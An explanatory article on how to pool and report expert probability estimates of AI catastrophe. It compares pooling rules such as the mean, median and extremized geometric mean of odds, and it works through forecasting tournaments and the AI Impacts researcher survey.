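Very few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters persuaded the other group much in four months, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence confirming their views once there was little risk of being proved wrong. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also blamed the format. Much of the discussion took place in written threads among mostly anonymous teammates, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Discussion evidently does not remove the disagreement, so an average taken afterwards hides as much of it as one taken before.

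Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, might have shown whose estimates to trust. In both groups, the people with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, but the experts' figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

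Some of the short-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% from experts. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, with experts further from the actual results. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views on long-term risk.

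In the same results, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical participant's by about one standard deviation. This is good evidence for using medians on questions that resolve within a few years, but it gives an outsider no reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

### Two outlooks or one scale

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that AI experts fall into two clusters. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 (10%) rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off if they behave badly. Others expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought that researchers should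 worry about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

Experts' answers can be correlated without the experts falling into two groups. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread along one scale from unworried to very worried. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but people don't divide into two types by size. Some of the correlations in Field's network of beliefs are also fairly weak, as low as 0.25.

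The averages don't show whether opinion is split. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the mean was 3.13, close to neutral, and the standard deviation was 1.19. Half the respondents at 2 and half at 4 would give a standard deviation of 1, and an even spread over all five options would give 1.4. A reader would need to know how many people chose each option to tell these patterns apart. The outlooks did overlap somewhat. 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

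The evidence of a difference between professions is better, because Field did not derive those groups from the answers. On the same statement, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

### Agreement on the average, disagreement on the worst case

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They surveyed 272 experts in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

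Asking for a whole distribution reveals disagreements that a single score would hide. If one expert puts all 100 points on the middle level and another puts 50 on negligible and 50 on catastrophic, both have an expected score of 3, but the first sees no chance of catastrophe and the second sees an even chance. The study found a similar but less stark pattern, with median scores clustered around the middle level, "substantial", while experts differed sharply over how many points to give to catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), than about risks like cybercrime.

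The study's main figures are nevertheless means. Its mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities is 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the mean, not the range of expert opinion. A panel of 65 people split about evenly between estimates of 2% and 41% would have about the same mean and an interval of about the same width, but no one's estimate would fall inside it. The 21.5% figure is also not comparable with the tournament's, because here "catastrophic" includes a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

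Saeri and colleagues used an explicit test of consensus for ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them. At least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be on it. The second condition is essential because a split panel can meet the first. If half the experts choose 2 and half choose 4, the median is 3 and every answer is within one point of it, even though nobody chose 3.

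The ratings of how vulnerable different groups are to each risk passed this test 81% of the time when the median was 5, "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was 3, "moderately vulnerable". Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a median of 5 requires about half the experts to have chosen 5, while a median of 3 can occur even if none of them chose 3. Even so, readers have reason to be wary of "moderately" in a table of medians, since it may be a false middle value.

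### Finding the question that divides people

Respondents at 2% and 80% may expect different futures, or they may have different events in mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked into this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to the tournament. In spring 2023 they brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The organisers recruited people because they disagreed, which makes the reasons for the disagreement easier to study but means the gap can't be used to estimate how common either view is.

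Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Most of the split disappeared when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, for which the medians were 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

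A dividing question is most useful if it will have an answer soon, but the groups found few of these. One of their best was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

Researchers can also ask for a second estimate that assumes one of the disputed points. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Without it, their medians for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%. The assumption reduced the ratio between the two groups'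 medians only from about nine to six, so different expectations about when such AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts, 11% about values and roughly 4% about definitions. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a serious failure.

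Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companionship than in the one about existential risk, because the guests disagreed about what counts as a genuine human relationship. The sample was too small to be sure. The conclusions were incompatible in 82% of the pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, but in only 26% of those about companionship.

The low share for definitions applies to arguments made at length, in which guests could explain what they meant. Respondents to a one-line survey question may have had different catastrophes in mind. If so, averaging their answers makes little sense, and the researchers should define the event and ask again. If respondents disagree about a forecast or a cause, the researchers can publish that disagreement along with the estimates.

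### What to publish

Anyone who publishes an aggregate of opinion on AI risk should show four things beside it:

- **The full distribution.** The best form is a list of every answer, with names removed. A chart should have narrow ranges, use both scales and state the number of zeros.
- **The quartiles.** These are the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the answers. They are far more informative than a confidence interval around the mean, but they can't replace the distribution. The ten assessors have quartiles of 2% and 80%, and so might a group spread evenly in between.
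- **The share in each camp.** This needs stated boundaries, such as "half below 5%, half above 70%, nobody in between". If the answers have no clear gap, the publisher should say so and not invent camps.
- **The question that divides the respondents.** Asking for a sentence of explanation with each estimate is often enough to find it.

A report can show a split in two sentences. For the ten assessors, it might read: "Five of the ten put the risk by 2100 at 2% and five at 80%, so the mean of 41% matches no one's estimate. Those who gave 2% expect developers to notice dangerous behaviour in time to correct it, and those who gave 80% do not."

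## Choosing a rule for combining probabilities

Some decisions still require a single figure even when every answer is published. A government comparing the price of a safeguard with the risk it reduces has to put one probability into the calculation. The ten assessors' answers combine to 41%, 22% or 10%, depending on the pooling rule, and competent people defend each rule.

The table applies five rules to the ten assessors, to the same panel with an eleventh member, and to the skewed panel from the first section, whose answers were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 15 and 40%.

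| Rule | Ten assessors | Eleventh says 2% | Eleventh says 80% | Skewed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 41% | 37% | 45% | 8% |
| Trimmed mean (one answer dropped at each end) | 41% | 37% | 45% | 4.9% |
| Median | 41% | 2% | 80% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 22% | 18% | 27% | 4.1% |
| The same, extremized by 1.73 | 10% | 7% | 15% | 0.4% |

### The five formulas

The mean, or *linear pool*, is

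*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where the weights *w* add up to 1 and each equals 1/*n* in the plain version. It suits an outsider who thinks that one of several rival accounts is right. Its weakness is that the highest answers swamp the others when most probabilities are small. If nine people say one in a million and a tenth says 10%, the mean is 1%. If the nine then raise their estimates a thousandfold, it is still only 1.1%.

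The median suits a group with one main cluster and a few wild answers, because it doesn't matter how wild they are.

The *trimmed mean* is a compromise between the mean and the median. The analyst sorts the answers, drops the same number from each end and averages the rest. This removes a single extreme answer, but it doesn't resolve a split between two camps of five. Trimming the ten assessors' answers removes the same number from each camp, so the average stays at 41%. Heavier trimming makes the result behave more like the median. With eleven assessors and four answers dropped at each end, the result is 28% or 54%, depending on which camp the eleventh joins.

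The geometric mean of odds, which is the yes-or-no form of the *logarithmic pool*, multiplies everyone's odds and takes the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Half the assessors have odds of 1/49 and half have odds of 4, so the pooled odds are √(1/49 × 4) = 2/7, which is a probability of 2/9, or 22%. The rule gives equal weight to equal ratios of odds, so an assessor who moves from 1% to 0.1% changes the result about as much as one who moves from 50% to 9%. The result is therefore sensitive to very small answers, which may be well-founded or careless.

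*Extremizing* raises the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1, which multiplies the log-odds by *d* and pushes the probability away from 50%. With *d* = 1.73, odds of 2/7 become 0.114, a probability of about 10%. It is meant to correct for underconfidence, and the main difficulty is choosing *d*.

The choice of rule matters little when estimates lie near the middle of the scale. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) compare rules on estimates of 30% and 80%, for which the mean is 55% and the geometric mean of odds gives 57%. The rules diverge when some estimates are close to 0% or 100%, as they often are for extinction.

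### Why the median jumps

Suppose a survey samples *n* people from a large profession. The share of the sample below the profession's true median varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), or 5 percentage points for 100 people. To find the sample's own median, one has to move along the scale until exactly half the answers lie below. The distance depends on how tightly opinion is packed there. If *f* is the density of opinion at the median (the share of people per unit of the scale), the typical distance is 1/(2*f*√*n*). The variance of the sample median is the square of this:

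1/(4*nf*²).

For 100 people whose opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, *f* is about 0.04 per point. The median is then typically off by 1.25 points and the mean by 1, so choosing the median loses little accuracy.

Between two camps *f* is close to zero, so the formula gives an enormous variance. The formula is only an approximation and breaks down at that point, but the sample median does vary widely, since it will land in one camp or the other. A larger sample does not help if the profession is evenly split. If half its members give 2% and half give 80%, the median of a random sample with an odd number of people will be 2% half the time and 80% the other half. The mean of 101 such estimates is typically off by about 4 points, and the mean of 10,001 by about 0.4. Even if 55% of the profession gives 2%, about one in six surveys of 101 people will have a median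 of 80%.

With an even number of answers, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the two middle ones, which can hide how unstable it is. The ten assessors' two middle answers are 2% and 80%. Averaging these probabilities gives 41%, but averaging their log-odds gives 22%. The reported median therefore depends on which scale the analyst's software uses.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends combining estimates with the median, which is less sensitive to outliers. This is good advice for the skewed panel, but for a split panel the median reflects which camp is larger, even though it is reported as a probability.

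### Answers meant to move the result

Some respondents may exaggerate their answers to bring the published figure closer to their own estimate. If one of the ten assessors does this by answering 100% instead of 80%, the mean rises from 41% to 43%. If everyone in the high camp does the same, the mean rises to 51%, and if the low camp responds by answering 0%, it falls to 50%. The mean then depends only on how many people wanted a higher figure and how many wanted a lower one.

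The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme answers. If one member of the low camp answers one in a million instead of 2%, the result falls from 22% to 10%. If instead one member of the high camp answers 99.9999% rather than 80%, the result rises from 22% to 50%.

With an odd number of answers, nobody can move the median closer to their own estimate by exaggerating. If someone whose estimate is above the median gives an even higher answer, the median stays the same. They can only move it by answering below it, which moves it further from their estimate.

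The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that a rule must take a median if it treats everyone alike, never chooses a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction, and gives nobody a reason to lie. The organisers may add fixed answers of their own before taking the median. Moulin assumed that each person has one favourite result and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side.

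These added answers can prevent the jump. Suppose the organisers add nine, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The median of all nineteen answers is 50%. With an eleventh assessor and ten evenly spaced additions, it is 45% or 55%, depending on which camp the newcomer joins. This rule is stable and safe from exaggeration, but its 50% comes from where the organisers put their additions and gives almost no information about AI.

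The danger of exaggeration depends on the setting. In an anonymous survey of thousands, a single respondent can hardly affect any of these figures. Members of a panel of ten have a strong motive to exaggerate if the panel's figure triggers a costly policy. A plain median would remove that motive, but in a split panel the choice of members would decide the result, so people would probably argue about who gets a seat instead.

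### A single answer of zero

An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so a single one makes the product of the odds zero. If nine people say 80% and one says 0%, the geometric mean of odds gives a combined probability of 0%. If another person says 100%, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Tammet and colleagues point out that software that returns 50% in this case follows a convention that is not part of the rule.

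Replacing the zero with a tiny number only makes the result depend on the number chosen. If one of the five assessors at 2% had said 0%, replacing that zero with one in a million would give a pooled figure of 10%, while one in a billion would give 5%. The mean would fall only from 41% to 40.8%.

This sensitivity is sometimes an advantage. Suppose an uncertain outsider puts the probability of an event at 10%, and a well-informed insider puts it at either one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. The mean is about 5% in both cases, so it reflects little of what the insider knows. The geometric mean of odds is 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second. This is an improvement only if the low answer reflects knowledge. Few people can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance, and a rule that depends heavily on that distinction needs better estimates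 than most surveys provide.

Survey designers can reduce the problem by asking anyone who answers 0% whether they mean less than 1%, less than one in a thousand or strictly impossible. If the data already contain zeros, the analyst should either use a different rule or publish the results for two or three values that replace zero.

### What each family of rules preserves

Theorists also compare pooling rules by their formal properties. The mean and the geometric mean of odds each have one that the other lacks.

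The mean agrees with *marginal probabilities*, which means that the pooled probability of a catastrophe depends only on the probabilities people gave for a catastrophe, however the questionnaire divides up the other possibilities. The logarithmic pool lacks this property when there are more than two outcomes. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, in which one person's probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the other's are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both give the first outcome 25%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 26%, because it gives the outcomes they disagree about a lower probability than the mean would, and the probabilities must still sum to 100%.

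A larger disagreement makes the effect severe. Suppose two assessors both put catastrophe at 25%. One gives 74% to a safe world with rapid AI progress and 1% to a safe world with slow progress, and the other swaps those two figures. Pooling all three outcomes gives a 59% probability of catastrophe, while pooling only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" leaves it at 25%.

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, *external Bayesianity*. If everyone agrees on the strength of new evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. For example, if a laboratory publishes a finding that all ten assessors consider four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, each assessor multiplies their odds by four, and the pooled odds also rise fourfold.

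| Order | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 74% | 53% |
| Update, then pool | 51% | 53% |

An outsider who regards the two camps as rival accounts can explain the gap between the mean's two answers, which might otherwise look like a serious defect. The high camp thought the finding much more likely than the low camp did, so the finding's publication is evidence for the high camp. The outsider's trust in that camp should rise from 50% to 76%. Averaging the updated estimates with the new weights gives 74%, the same as averaging before updating. Keeping the weights equal gives 51%. Anyone who uses the mean should therefore revise the weights as evidence comes in.

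No ordinary rule has both properties when there are three or more outcomes. As the first section explained, only arithmetic means respect both marginal probabilities and unanimity. *LLM-Prior* (2025) recounts a proof by Genest and colleagues that only logarithmic pools are externally Bayesian. The only rule that belongs to both families copies a single assessor and ignores everyone else. A survey that asks only for the probability of a catastrophe avoids this conflict, because with two outcomes the geometric mean of odds depends only on the probabilities that assessors give for the catastrophe. The conflict returns if the survey also asks how the catastrophe would come about.

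Baccelli and Stewart give another argument for the logarithmic pool. They imagine people who start with the same probabilities, each learn a fact that rules out some possibilities, and then announce their full set of updated probabilities. In their example, one person learns that the fourth of four equally likely possibilities is false, and another learns that the second and third are false. Together they know that the first is true. The logarithmic pool gives it 100%, because it rules out any possibility to which either person assigns zero. The mean gives it 42%. Baccelli and Stewart prove that in this setting the logarithmic pool always matches what someone with all the facts would conclude, while the mean never does unless everyone has learned the same thing.

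The assumptions are strict, as the paper acknowledges. Everything people learn must be true, they must report probabilities for every possibility, and all their disagreement must come from different information. The paper quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an exchange of information, but not when people have "'innate' differences in priors". AI researchers who give one number each, and who started with different expectations about technology, do not meet these conditions. A reported probability of zero would be a valuable discovery if the conditions held, but in an actual survey it is more likely to be a rounded guess.

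### Why averages are too cautious

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that the average of several calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated, unless the forecasts are all the same. The average is underconfident, meaning it is too close to the middle.

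When two forecasters agree but each has evidence the other lacks, their agreement can justify more confidence than either has alone, just as a doctor can be more confident in a dose that a colleague worked out independently. Tammet and colleagues simulate an event with a 50% chance, where one forecaster sees a picture about the event and the other reads a text about it. When both correctly report 80%, the average is 80%, but the event happens 94% of the time.

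The size of the correction depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, illustrates this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also 2/3, but if they saw separate flips of that coin and both came up heads, it is 4/5. Both forecasters report 2/3 in either case, so no formula that uses only their reports can be right in both.

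*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that both the mean and the logarithmic pool average the experts' evidence, although separate evidence should be added together. Extremizing partly corrects for this. For two forecasters with a 50% starting point, Tammet and colleagues find that the right power *d* is 2 if their evidence is entirely separate and 1 (no extremizing) if it is identical. When they share one observation and each has one private observation, the best power is 1.2, which still leaves some error because the right correction differs from case to case.

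Ranjan and Gneiting correct the mean by passing it through an adjustable curve. Analysts estimate the curve's shape from past forecasts and outcomes, as *Forecast combinations* explains, but there are no past outcomes for extinction.

### Extremizing away from what?

The usual practice of pushing a pooled probability away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain. Combining their evidence should raise the figure, but pushing away from 50% lowers it. The right point to push away from is the *base rate*, the probability before anyone looked at the evidence, which here is 20%.

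With base rate *b*, the formula is

pooled log-odds = log-odds of *b* + *d* × (average log-odds − log-odds of *b*).

For the ten assessors and *d* = 1.73, the base rate determines almost everything:

| Assumed base rate | Extremized result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 77% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 10% |

An analyst who thought catastrophe was unlikely before considering the evidence should treat the average of 22% as alarming and raise it, while one who started at 50% should treat it as reassuring and lower it. If all ten assessors had completely separate evidence, *d* would be 10. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that the log-odds contributed by each piece of evidence are then added to those of the base rate. The combined estimate would be 99.9% with a base rate of 10%, and less than 1 in 250,000 with a base rate of 50%.

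Nobody knows the base rate for AI catastrophe. People disagree about whether to estimate it from the history of new technologies, the history of species displaced by more capable ones, or something else, and much of the division between the camps comes from this disagreement. The 10% base rate in the first table therefore depends on one answer to a disputed question.

The factor of 1.73 also has a narrower basis than it may seem. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) treat aggregation as a game in which the analyst chooses a rule and an opponent then distributes information among the experts to make the rule do badly. The one condition on the opponent is roughly that each additional expert's information adds less when more is already known. The analyst's score is the share of the possible improvement over the base rate that the rule is guaranteed to achieve.

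With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% of the possible improvement, averaging guarantees 34%, and averaging followed by extremizing away from a known base rate guarantees 41%. The best extremizing factor rises towards √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows. But when the base rate is unknown, as it is for AI risk, Neyman and Roughgarden also find that no method can guarantee substantially more than plain averaging.

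Neyman and Roughgarden's rule also applies to the average of the forecasts themselves. The figure of 10% comes from applying their factor to log-odds, which they did not analyse. Moving the mean of 41% to 1.73 times its distance from 50% gives 34%.

A modest amount of extremizing is easier to defend. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* proves that, for calibrated forecasters with differing amounts of information, extremizing the combined forecast slightly is more likely to improve it than to harm it. The proof does not show the same for a change as large as 22% to 10%.

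### What accuracy tests have found

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested pooling rules on forecasts that more than 1,300 people made on 69 questions about international politics. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate, and the plain geometric mean of odds did better than the mean and the median.

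Metaculus, a public forecasting website, provides a larger test. The table covers 899 yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known. It gives the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
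| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The 36% in the last row is the share of these questions that turned out "yes". Forecasters could not have known this share, so the row makes the method look somewhat better than it would have been in practice, but the share appears to have been fairly steady over time. Forecasting 36% for every question would have scored 0.230, so all five rules did far better than the base rate alone. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule by more than switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds did.

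Two earlier results suggest that winning one comparison is not enough reason to choose a rule. In an analysis of 847 Metaculus questions, a different rule, the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, had a slight advantage. This rule pulls forecasts towards zero, which helped because Metaculus users had been giving "yes" too high a probability. The advantage disappeared when the analysis was rerun, and the recommendation to use the rule was withdrawn. In the same analysis, extremizing with a power of 2.5 made forecasts worse on a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The later test used lower powers, of about 1.5 to 1.7.

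Accuracy tests that only count right and wrong calls can miss these differences altogether. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two forecasts, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the multiplying rule always fall on the same side of 50%. But in the simulation with the picture and the text, someone who bet on 100 events using the mean would end up with about 1/478 as much money as someone who used the correct rule. When the two forecasts instead described alternative situations, only one of which was real, the mean was exactly right and a bettor using the multiplying rule steadily lost money.

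### From elections to extinction

These tests are good evidence about how to combine forecasts on questions like those on Metaculus, but much weaker evidence about how to combine estimates when people disagree about the risk of extinction. For Metaculus-style questions, the geometric mean of odds should be the default, and mild extremizing probably helps.

The scores are averages over hundreds of questions, and on most of them the forecasters presumably did not split into two groups with very different estimates. All the rules give similar results when estimates are close together, so the tests are least informative about cases of wide disagreement, where the choice of rule matters most. A separate comparison on questions with widely scattered forecasts would be more relevant.

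The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and one of 0.2% scores 0.000004, both negligible compared with the typical scores in the table. A rule could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about rare events and still get the best score.

Extremizing works on short-range questions because forecasters have different information and are, as a group, too cautious. Differences in information don't seem to explain the dispute about AI. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shared their arguments for four months and hardly changed their forecasts. They should have changed them a good deal if they had mainly been missing one another's evidence. It is also unknown whether the average p(doom) is too cautious, because people get no feedback on such forecasts.

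The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when opinions vary widely but don't fall into separate camps. An earlier example described people whose log-odds follow a single bell curve, centred on a probability of about 8%. The tournament's answers had roughly this shape. The group's geometric mean of odds and median are both 8%, but a minority with very high estimates raises its mean to 32%. If everyone is judging the same evidence and makes random errors on the log-odds scale, 8% is the sensible summary. If each person instead has their own theory of how AI will develop, and one of the theories is right, an outsider who trusts them equally should say 32%. The published risk can therefore differ fourfold depending on what is assumed about why people disagree, and no test on resolved questions has settled which assumption is correct for AI.

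### Which assumption supports which rule

| What the analyst believes about the answers | Rule | Result for the ten assessors |
|---|---|---|
| They come from rival accounts, one of which is right | Mean, with weights for how far the analyst trusts each account | 41% with equal trust |
| They are judgements of the same evidence, with random errors in log-odds | Geometric mean of odds | 22% |
| They rest on partly separate evidence, and the base rate is known | Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from the base rate | From 10% to 77% for base rates between 50% and 1% |
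| Most form one cluster, but a few are careless or exaggerated | Median or trimmed mean | Not suitable, because there are two clusters |

The first row fits the ten assessors best, since five estimates of exactly 2% and five of exactly 80% do not look like random errors around a common value. The second row fits a single broad group better. The third needs a base rate that both sides would accept, and there is currently none for AI catastrophe.

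Experts sometimes give a curve instead of one probability, for instance when they estimate the year AI will reach some level of ability. *bayprior* (2026), which describes a tool for combining such curves, recommends first measuring how much they overlap, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). If the overlap is low, combining them may hide a real disagreement, and the analyst should report the curves separately.

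An analyst who can't decide between the assumptions can still check whether the choice affects the decision. Protection against a loss of 100 units is worth buying for 5 units whether the probability is 41%, 22% or 10%. At a price of 30 units, it is worth buying only at 41%, so the analyst has to defend the choice of rule openly. The choice can also determine whether a promise to act when the risk exceeds 10% applies. With a base rate of 50%, raising the power from 1.73 to 1.8 lowers the ten assessors' combined probability from 10.3% to 9.5%.

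## Reading the surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures on what AI researchers expect come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey's largest published round. In October 2023, the team contacted researchers who had recently published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded. The survey asked, among other things, how likely AI is to cause human extinction and when machines will be able to do all human work.

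The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the opinions in it date from 2023. Grace (2025) wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she had run another round in 2024 and that results were "coming soon". The 2023 round still appears to be the latest with published results.

The preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), includes a combined forecast for when AI will solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, with no further human input. The forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2050, 27 years after the survey. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. Even if that proof involved too much human help to meet the survey's condition, researchers would probably give an earlier date today.

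### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

The best-known question asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, and the first and third quartiles were 19 points apart.

The mean, 16.2%, is more than three times the median, 5%, because some respondents gave much higher answers. The half who answered 5% or less contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half contribute at least 13.7.

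We can't tell from the mean, median and standard deviation whether the high answers form a tail or a second camp. If 80% of respondents had said 5% and the rest 61%, the median would be 5%, the mean 16.2% and the standard deviation 22 points, almost exactly as in the survey. But then the quartiles would be identical, whereas in the survey they were 19 points apart. Since the lower quartile can't exceed the median of 5%, the upper one can't exceed 24%. Grace and colleagues also report that 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. At most 25% can have answered above 24%, so at least 22% of all respondents answered between 10% and 24%.

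The mean of 16.2% is therefore higher than the typical answer, but unlike the ten assessors' 41%, it does not lie in an empty gap between two camps. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can plot them on both scales and look for smaller clusters.

News reports mostly used the median. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure summarizes the group poorly, because nearly half gave at least 10% and at least a quarter gave about 20%. The headlines also left out "severe disempowerment". Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that it may be a small part.

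Someone who has promised to act when the risk exceeds 10% would act if they used the mean but not if they used the median. The right choice depends on why the respondents disagreed, and the survey did not establish that.

### Four versions of the question

Grace and colleagues gave different versions of the extinction question to random subsets of respondents. All respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

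| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effects, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

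The estimates in the second row should not be higher than those in the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet the second row's mean is 3.2 points higher, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. The gap apparently arises because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between these two rows, although the share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. Most people choose round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half. The four-point rise could be due to chance, but the 2022 survey had the same two medians. A reporter who saw only the medians would overestimate how much the wording affected researchers' answers.

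A vote would have been just as sensitive to the wording. If the respondents had voted on whether the risk is at least 10%, the motion would have passed under the second wording but failed under the first and third.

The last row shows the opposite pattern, with the same median as the first row but a much lower mean. The answer format may explain this, since dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people of the four besides the worst. Only one respondent in ten gave the worst outcome 25% or more in this format. Someone citing the survey can therefore choose between means of 9% and 19%, or between medians of 5% and 10%.

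Changing the audience has a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the first question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% range. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, picked a range instead of writing a number, and answered a slightly different question more than two years later. Nobody can tell from the two averages how much each of these differences contributed.

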